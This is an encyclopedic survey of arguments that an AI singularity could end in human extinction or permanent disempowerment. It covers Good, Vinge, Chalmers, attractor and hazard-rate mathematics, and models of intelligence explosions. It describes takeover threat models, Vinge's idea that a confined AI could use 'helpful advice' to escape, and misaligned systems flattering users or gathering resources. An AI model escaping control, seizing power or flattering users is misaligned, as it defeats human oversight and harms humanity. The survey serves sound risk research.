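# Extinction attractors in the singularity debate

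## The singularity and the claim that it could end in extinction

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over improving AI, progress speeds up sharply, and machines far surpass human abilities. Writers disagree about whether it will happen and whether it would be good. Some expect an end to disease and poverty. Others fear that humanity would permanently lose control of its future or go extinct.

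"Extinction attractor" is an unsettled term for the family of arguments behind the fear that the singularity could end in extinction. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a changing system moves toward from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Applied to AI, the term means that feedback loops in AI development could pull civilisation toward extinction, or toward a permanent loss of human control, and that the outcome would then sustain itself. This is a stronger claim than that AI is dangerous, and different authors have argued for parts of it separately.

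The subject reached a wide audience in September 2026. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The arguments are more than sixty years old.

### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

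The idea in its modern form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He already thought this might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

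The better-known statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

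People who quote the passage often leave that condition out, as the writer James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also came across a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for a computing award. Good, then eighty-two, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep humans from preventing a machine takeover. He did not withdraw his argument for an explosion in the note.

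The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

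Vinge used "the end of the human era" to mean more than extinction. He called physical extinction one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, since machines might treat people as people treat animals. His main contribution to the later debate is a set of reasons why nobody would stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans one ensures that someone else gets it first. Confining the machine would also fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. Vinge did allow that the singularity might never happen, if hardware stopped improving because nobody could automate the design work.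 He also thought people could still influence the outcome by choosing how the process began, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may be hard to see.

These are forceful assertions more than worked-out arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing structure in *The Singularity*. He first separated three uses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, and the very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

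He then defined three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that and AI++ within decades more, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

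The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, the total improvement would be only about 21%, too little for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself, but he expected the opposite pattern because small differences in ability between human designers already make large differences to what they design. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue.

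Chalmers lists "an end to the human race" among the dangers of a singularity and a cure for all known diseases among the benefits, and he declines to settle whether the outcome would be good or bad. His argument goes only as far as superintelligence, so concluding that extinction would follow requires further premises.

### Superintelligence, alignment and feedback

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A system can meet this definition whether or not it has experiences. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The words "nearly all" matter because a machine could become extremely good at programming without becoming equally good at science, persuasion or war. Chalmers treats the link between these abilities as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them would improve together for an intelligence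 explosion to matter.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. A misaligned AI pursues aims that they did not intend and would reject. In a mild case, a system trained to earn high ratings from users learns to flatter them instead of informing them. Good's wish to give machines "the aim of serving human beings" is a wish for alignment. His later condition, that the machine tell us how to keep it under control, is a different safeguard, because people might control a misaligned system or lose control of an aligned one.

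*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that a misaligned system needs neither consciousness nor hostility to cause great harm, and that extra resources or continued operation might help it toward almost any objective. The paper is equally clear that this does not mean every capable system seeks power. People could also do enormous damage with AI that works exactly as they intend.

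Feedback occurs when the effects of a change influence the change itself. In reinforcing feedback, the effects push the change further in the same direction. In a bank run, for example, some depositors withdraw their money because they fear that the bank will fail. The bank sells assets at a loss to pay them, which weakens its finances and gives more depositors good reason to withdraw. In corrective feedback, the effects oppose the change. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm again. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms don't mean good and bad.

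Most real systems contain both reinforcing and corrective loops. A central bank can halt a bank run by lending the bank enough cash to pay all its depositors. A thermostat fails to protect the pipes if the heater is too small or comes on hours late. Good's explosion is a reinforcing loop, in which better AI does better AI research. People hope that corrective loops will restrain it, as when a developer notices a fault and retrains the system, or a government sees an accident and tightens the law. Chalmers remarked that most feedback loops in nature stop growing for lack of resources such as energy. He thought the same could happen to AI, though probably not before many generations of AI+.

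### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Acceleration: AI speeds its own development, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI.
2. Loss of control: control over important decisions passes from humans to AI systems. This could happen by seizure, when AI systems take power against the will of humans (a takeover). It could happen by erosion, when people hand over work and decisions step by step (gradual disempowerment). Or it could happen by selection, when AI systems that secure more copies, money and computing power crowd out systems that serve people better.
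3. Failed correction: human responses come too late or too weakly to reverse the loss.
4. Persistence: the resulting state keeps itself in place.
5. Endpoint: that state is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a condition in which humans survive but can never again regain control of their collective future.

Sienicki and Sienicki also recognise an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some humans may survive, as a terminal outcome. In the five-premise argument, a collapse matters mainly because it could lead to extinction.

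The two endpoints do not require the same premises. Permanent disempowerment requires loss of control, failed correction and persistence, and it follows from them by definition. People might even live comfortably in that condition, and Sienicki and Sienicki allow for material prosperity in their account of it. Persistence is the hardest premise to establish, because saying that people would never regain control is a very strong claim about any political or economic arrangement.

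Extinction also requires loss of control and failed correction, along with a reason why every human being would die. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that financial collapse, regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not provide such a reason, since people live in many places and under different conditions, and some may adapt. Once extinction is complete, it persists because nobody remains to undo it. Persistence needs separate support only if extinction comes slowly, after a long period in which humans have lost control but could in principle regain it.

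Neither endpoint strictly requires acceleration. Fast progress makes both more likely because it widens the gap between machines and people and leaves less time to respond. A takeover by a system far beyond human ability depends heavily on fast progress, but a slow handover of decisions could be completed at an ordinary pace. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI systems more limited than humans in some fields can still be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

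One can therefore consistently accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone who accepts acceleration but denies loss of control expects Good's utopia. Someone who accepts both but thinks correction would work expects a bad, perhaps terrible, episode followed by recovery. Someone else may accept every step up to persistence but see no reason why machines in charge of the world would kill anybody. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and the whole chain can be no more probable than its least probable step.

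Four camps have formed around these choices. The first expects a sudden takeover, in which a misaligned superintelligence would seize decisive control before anyone could organise a response. The second expects a gradual loss of influence, as people give up their roles in the economy, culture and government until no realistic way back remains. The third doubts the acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), for example, the philosopher David Thorstad finds too little evidence that machine intelligence could grow at an accelerating rate for as long as an explosion requires. The fourth, which includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expects society to correct course by finding countermeasures as the dangers appear.

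Some of the camps' views are compatible. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. His objection strongly challenges the scenario of a takeover by a superintelligence but barely applies to gradual disempowerment.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to extract the premises from arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% in the debate over jobs. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect, and seldom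 over present facts. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity but not from an existential one. They disagree largely about how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable.

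## What an attractor is, and whether extinction is one

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could recover if advanced AI went badly wrong. Mathematics has several terms for states that are hard to leave, and extinction fits some of them much better than others.

### States that last

A state is a full description of a system at one moment. The system's dynamics are the rules by which it moves from one state to the next.

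An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves toward and returns to after a small disturbance. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there if nudged, so the bottom is an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the marble ends up there, in this case everywhere inside the rim. A large enough disturbance can push a system out of an attractor, as when a hard flick sends the marble over the rim. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, such as a heartbeat that returns to its usual rhythm after a fright.

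An absorbing state is one that a system cannot leave once it has entered, and it need not be an attractor. For a gambler who must stop playing when he runs out of money, ruin is absorbing because he can never win anything back. If the odds favour him, ruin is not an attractor, because his money grows on average and this usually takes him further from ruin. A long enough run of bad luck can still ruin him.

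The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use a newer term, "persistent state", in *The case for strong longtermism* to explain how an action today could still matter in the very distant future. They begin with the space S of every possible state of the world at a single moment, described in complete detail. The history of the universe is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, given the dynamics of the universe, whenever the world is in A, the expected time before it leaves A is extremely long.

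Because A is a set, the world can change enormously while staying inside it. Greaves and MacAskill count the existence of humanity as a persistent state, which covers both the Stone Age and the present. The definition is also easier to satisfy than it may seem, because it uses expected time, a probability-weighted average that a small chance of a very long stay can dominate. A state with a 99% chance of ending within a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected duration of about ten million years, so it would count as persistent even though it would probably end soon.

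The definition does not require anything to draw the world into A. For example, being uranium-238 is a persistent state, since an atom of it lasts more than six billion years on average. The state is not absorbing, because the atom eventually decays, and it is not an attractor, because nothing then turns the atom back into uranium-238.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill gave almost the same definition under the name "attractor state". Once the world is in such a state A, it "tends to remain in A for an extremely long time". The later name is better, since both definitions describe staying in a state rather than moving toward it.

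### What the word "attractor" adds

Human extinction is an absorbing state, or as close to one as anything in the real world. Nobody would be left to reverse it, and Greaves and MacAskill call the chance that humanity would evolve again minuscule. They called extinction an attractor state "par excellence" in their draft and a persistent state "par excellence" in the 2021 paper, both times because it lasts.

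For extinction to be an attractor in the mathematical sense, civilisation would also have to move toward it by itself from some range of nearby states in which people are still alive, and small recoveries would have to fail.

Extinction is an attractor for many species in a narrow range of situations. When a population becomes very small, its members struggle to find mates, inbreeding harms them, and a single bad winter can kill all that remain. Ecologists call the tendency of sparse populations to grow more slowly or shrink the Allee effect. Extinction therefore has a basin of attraction even for humans, but it probably includes only populations of up to some thousands of people, and more than eight billion are alive.

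An extinction attractor in the singularity debate would need a far wider basin, one that includes a rich civilisation of billions of people who have handed much of their work to AI. Whether the basin is that wide is the contestable part of the claim, and the permanence of extinction is not evidence that it is.

### A toy model of losing influence

A simple equation shows how a society could slide into such a basin. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be the share of influence that humans have over a society's important decisions, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Suppose that x changes over time according to

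dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a)

where a is a threshold between 0 and 1. The left side is the speed at which human influence grows, or shrinks if it is negative. For any x between 0 and 1, the factors x and 1 − x are positive, so the direction depends only on x − a. Above the threshold, human influence grows toward 1, perhaps because people who still understand their institutions can take back more of the work. Below it, influence shrinks toward 0, because people with little influence cannot defend what they have left. Both 0 and 1 are attractors, and a is the boundary between their basins.

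If a = 0.3 and a society is at x = 0.4, the speed is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, so human influence grows and the society recovers. If growing dependence on AI then raises a to 0.5, because people need more influence than before to keep any, the speed becomes 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.024. The society now declines as fast as it was recovering, without a war, an accident or an attack. When a rises, x is still 0.4, so someone tracking only human influence would notice nothing wrong at that moment.

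The timing of a response also matters. With a at 0.5, human influence takes about three units of the model's time to fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The society recovers if reformers bring a back to 0.3 before then, but after that the same change no longer stops the decline, because x is already below the old threshold. Reformers would then have to reduce dependence below its original level or find a way to raise x directly.

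The equation also shows how an absorbing state differs from an attractor. When a = 0, dx/dt becomes x²(1 − x), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so a society with any human influence returns to full control. But dx/dt is still zero at x = 0, so a society that somehow lost all human influence would never regain any. Zero is therefore an absorbing state but not an attractor, because nearby values of x move away from it.

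The pull toward zero in the first version comes from the choice of equation. Whether real societies have a threshold like a, and whether AI is raising it, are questions about economics and politics. The model also does not distinguish people who are alive but have no influence from people who are dead. A model of extinction itself would need at least to treat humans and AI systems as separate populations.

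### Repeated risk and the time of perils

Repeated exposure to risk can also make extinction nearly certain, even with no pull toward it. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of surviving until time T is exp(−H), where H is the integral of h(t) from now until T.

If the hazard of extinction stays at 0.2% a year, it adds up to 2 over 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is exp(−2), or about 13.5%. If the hazard instead starts at 0.2% a year and decays as exp(−t/100), with t in years, the total never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

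| Years from now | Chance of survival, constant hazard | Chance of survival, decaying hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 82% |
| 10,000 | about 2 in a billion | 82% |

The two cases look similar for the first century but diverge widely afterwards. The hazard must also fall fast enough for the chance of survival to level off above zero. A hazard of 0.2/(100 + t) a year also starts at 0.2%, but it falls too slowly. The chance of survival is about 62% after 1,000 years and 16% after a million, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

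If the risk of extinction is the same every year, extinction is certain in the long run, but the civilisation is in no more danger in year 900 than in year 1. Near an extinction attractor, the risk would depend on the state of the civilisation and would rise as the population shrank or people lost influence. The claim that humanity will eventually die out is therefore much weaker than the claim that extinction is an attractor.

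The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that humanity's actual hazard resembles the decaying case. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets whose inhabitants suddenly acquire world-altering technology. Some set limits and get through the danger, and the others perish. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) defines the hypothesis as saying that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. Existential risk here covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

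Thorstad examines the hypothesis because the case for spending heavily on survival depends on it. He assumes a pessimistic risk of 20% a century, close to the 18% that a constant 0.2% a year produces. If that risk never falls, the whole expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life. Preventing a catastrophe now gains little, because another will probably follow soon. He calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, but only a tenth of one century if the perils last fifty centuries.

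Thorstad doubts that the drop will come. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Sagan answered that humanity might grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that the hypothesis needs. Greater unity between countries would help, for example, since each country now has reason to count only harm to its own people. But several countries already contain at least 5% of humanity, so unity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to them.

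Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, as people become richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises and then falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, but the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Safety research can also create danger, because a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, though every country would prefer others to pay for global safety.

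These objections weaken the case for a falling hazard but don't show that the hazard is constant or high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year, the figure it attributes to Stern, and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 90%. The estimated hazard can also fall while the actual hazard stays constant. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should start with the average, 0.055%, and move toward 0.01% with every century that humanity survives, because survival is evidence for the lower figure.

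Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that matters most for the singularity, that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils. It could do this, for instance, by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. The hazard of extinction could then fall steeply even as humans permanently lost control.

### Tarsney's "Weak Attractors"

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) considers the opposite possibility, that hardly any state of civilisation lasts. He discusses it as an objection to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future, and calls the objection "Weak Attractors".

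Let S be a good state to aim for, such as the survival of the human species or the existence of just political institutions. According to the objection, even if people can make S substantially more probable a hundred years from now, they will hardly change its probability in a million years, because later events will wash out the difference. Let O₁ and O₂ be two things people could do now, and let Sₜ mean that the world is in S at time t. The objection is then that the gap |Pr(Sₜ | O₁) − Pr(Sₜ | O₂)| may be large at first but shrinks so quickly that little of the expected benefit lies in the far future.

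In a later version of the paper, Tarsney points out that a lasting difference requires the opposite of S to persist too. If the world would soon have reached S anyway, pushing it there early achieves little. Extinction meets this requirement almost perfectly, but bad institutions may not. Someone who accepts the objection can still agree that trivial differences last. Tarsney's example in the published version is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will probably still be there in a million years.

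In his model, "exogenous nullifying events" wash out the early difference. Whatever people did earlier, a negative event puts the world outside S and a positive event puts it into S. If such events arrive at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the early difference still matters after t years is exp(−rt), the same formula as for survival under a constant hazard.

Tarsney then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Cash transfers to very poor people would produce the equivalent of 3,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing existential catastrophe would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a deliberately tiny amount, two in a hundred trillion. In one version of the model, civilisation spreads to other stars, and its value grows roughly with the cube of time as it settles more space. The research is then the better choice if r is below about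 0.000182 a year, or one nullifying event every 5,500 years on average. In the other version, civilisation stays on Earth, and the research is better only if r is below about 0.00000004 a year, or one event every 25 million years. This Earth-only threshold rises to about 0.02, or one event every fifty years, if the research is more effective and the future more valuable than he assumed.

The wide gap between these thresholds shows how much depends on the inputs. Tarsney does not estimate r, but he is reasonably confident that it is below 1% a year and sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that they would not matter for trillions of years. The model assumes that influence fades, so it is not evidence that influence does fade. It also begins a thousand years from now, later than most people in the debate expect a singularity, if they expect one at all.

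In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody is justified in believing that any action available today will have a non-negligible good influence on events more than a billion years away. Even if he is right, his argument would not apply to a loss of human control that lasted a million years.

"Weak Attractors" is a much better objection to permanent disempowerment than to extinction. If wars, accidents and internal failures keep overturning every political order, they may overturn rule by AI systems too, and people could regain control. This assumes that such events would happen to a machine government about as often as to a human one, and that humans would benefit when it fell. After extinction, civilisation could return only if another intelligent species evolved on Earth or a civilisation arrived from elsewhere. Neither would bring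 people back, and Tarsney thinks it plausible that such replacements arise no more often than once in a million years.

### Bostrom's four families of futures

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts civilisation's long-term futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He does not describe them as attractors, but the comparison is useful.

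Extinction is the absorbing state in the list. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9% of all species that ever existed have died out. A small, constant risk of extinction over hundreds of millions of years would also produce such a figure, so the figure does not show that anything pulls species toward extinction.

Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end, would be a cyclic attractor. It would need a remarkably well-balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill the species. Bostrom expects any such cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable global civilisation or a posthuman condition.

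On a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. The plateau would be an attractor only if something stopped civilisation whenever it started to move beyond that level. Bostrom considers whether a worldwide decision to give up further development could do this. The decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control that might enforce it could itself transform the human condition. He therefore thinks a permanent plateau is relatively unlikely.

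Posthumanity is a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology. Bostrom treats the singularity as a sudden route to posthumanity, while other routes are gradual. If he is right that cycles and plateaus tend to break down, civilisation will eventually go extinct or become posthuman. This would be true even if neither outcome were an attractor. Posthumanity includes both Good's utopia and a world that AI systems run for their own purposes, so humans might or might not still be in control of a posthuman civilisation.

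### Hard cases

An asteroid strike could cause extinction without any attractor, because nothing about the way civilisation develops draws asteroids toward Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an undetected asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits Earth in the next hundred years, and they assume that such an impact would carry a 1% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction from such an impact in that period is then 1 in 15 billion. An attractor could matter after the impact, if so few people were left that their numbers kept falling on their own. The strike would then have pushed humanity into the small basin that most species have.

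A nuclear war with survivors is harder to classify. Bostrom thinks that even an all-out war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction. He also finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never rebuild from. On his view, a ruined world is not absorbing and probably not persistent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* raises the possibility that survivors of a collapse live on for a very long time without recovering, until an asteroid or supervolcano kills them. That would be a persistent state. The disagreement is about how quickly survivors would rebuild, which the initial death toll does not settle.

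Suppose next that AI rulers keep humans healthy, comfortable and powerless. Humanity would not be extinct, but Greaves and MacAskill count rule by a superintelligence as a persistent state, since it could last as long as civilisation does. Permanent disempowerment is a stronger condition, because by definition humans can never regain control. A regime that people could be expected to overthrow after ten million years would be persistent but not permanent. Whether any technology could make it permanent is a separate question. Even after a thousand years of such rule, the people living under it would not know whether it was absorbing. They could test whether it was an attractor by seeing whether small recoveries last. If people win back a court or a company and soon lose it again because AI systems run it better, society is being pulled back towards AI rule.

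The last case is a world in which uploaded minds replace all biological humans. An uploaded mind is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Bostrom distinguishes between a species dying out and leaving nothing behind, and a species turning into something different enough to count as a new form of life. He calls both extinction, and uploading everyone would be the second kind. Greaves and MacAskill would not count it as human extinction if the uploads had at least the moral status of people, because they use "human" for any descendants with at least that status, biological or not. Tarsney's criterion is broader still. The state he wants to preserve is roughly the existence of an intelligent civilisation in the region of the universe reachable from Earth, and a misaligned AI civilisation that had killed everyone might meet that description.

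The definition of extinction also affects whether it is absorbing. If every human died and capable machines survived with a record of human DNA, the machines might be able to create people again. Extinction would then last only as long as they chose not to.

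## Does AI that improves AI accelerate without limit?

An attractor needs something that moves civilisation toward it. The best-known candidate is Good's loop, in which better AI does more AI research and the research yields better AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as each round's improvements make the next more productive. It does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

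Progress need not accelerate when AI improves AI. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, but the work has also become harder. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next improvement harder.

### A model of the loop

Davidson and Houlden describe this balance with a number r, the returns to software research, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The paper builds on an argument by Eth and Davidson that fully automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion in software alone. "Software" here means the algorithms and training methods that determine what AI can do with a given stock of chips. The number r is how many times software capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling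 that total makes the software four times as capable.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software twice as capable does research twice as fast. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Because the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 2.8 and the third takes 2. Even an endless series of doublings would then finish within about 14 months (4 / (1 − 0.71)). If r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes about 35% longer. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research, but research also runs twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth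 is exponential.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1 month | 4 months | 13 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5 days | 4 months | nearly 5 years |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 13 months | 40 months | 18 years |

No real system can become infinitely capable, so at least one assumption must fail before month 14. The number of doublings before that failure is what matters.

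Ideas get harder to find in every column of the table. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that technological progress in general can accelerate while each step takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share methods and results.

Growth continues even when r is below 1. With r = 0.7, capability grows without limit and by a larger amount each year, although the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, by contrast, the total improvement never passes 21%. Still, full automation with r below 1 would not produce the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow.

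### What slows the loop down

Software that is twice as capable may not get twice as much research done. Davidson and Houlden include a separate parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a thousand copies of a researcher working for a day may achieve less than one copy working for a thousand days. If doubling capability speeds up research only 1.5 times and r is still 2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the endless series of doublings takes almost six years instead of 14 months. They also allow for a limit on how good software can become, which would end the acceleration whatever the value of r.

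AI research depends on experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use chips. A team with a new training method has to train models with it to see whether it works, and a run that needs a month of computing on the available chips takes a month however clever the researcher is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If progress needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for results. Nobody knows how fixed the proportions are, and one attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

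Work that people still do can also limit how fast the whole project goes. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the project goes at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, whose Claude models write most of the company's code.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they make that one free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can at most double it.

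Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In their extreme example, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms that would not raise capability until new data centres were built. Data could be a similar constraint. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and AI may be slower to produce good new data than good new code.

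Money can relieve several of these shortages. Better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data, which yield better AI. This economic loop is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres, but it allows the stock of chips to grow. Worldwide computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

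### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would keep accelerating until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He argues that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have not given strong enough reasons to expect this, but he does not claim that it is physically impossible.

Much of Thorstad's argument is about what "accelerating" would have to mean. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year is accelerating in the sense that each year adds more than the last, but its growth rate is constant. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. Neither fits the usual picture of an explosion, so most authors assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity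 on a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by month 17.9 and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad argues that such claims start out improbable and should be believed only on strong evidence.

He finds that the evidence suggests the opposite, because nearly every field of research gets harder as it advances. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell. Computer chips did double in capacity about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but companies kept up that pace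 only by spending far more on research, as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The chip figures, however, imply that r was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Keeping up a steady pace while productivity fell eighteenfold took about eighteen times as much research effort, a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity. Even so, chips did not improve explosively, because a chip with twice the capacity does not do twice as much chip research. People did most of that work, and their numbers and skill did not double every two years. Fully automating AI research would remove that obstacle, but not the shortage of chips and experiments.

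People can also dispute how much growth the argument for catastrophe needs. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A system only somewhat better than people at persuasion, hacking and planning, running in millions of copies, might be dangerous well before that. Four doublings in one year would be a sixteenfold gain, which could overwhelm many safeguards even if growth then levelled off. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. His paper is therefore a good response to confident predictions of an unlimited explosion, but a much weaker response to fears of a short burst.

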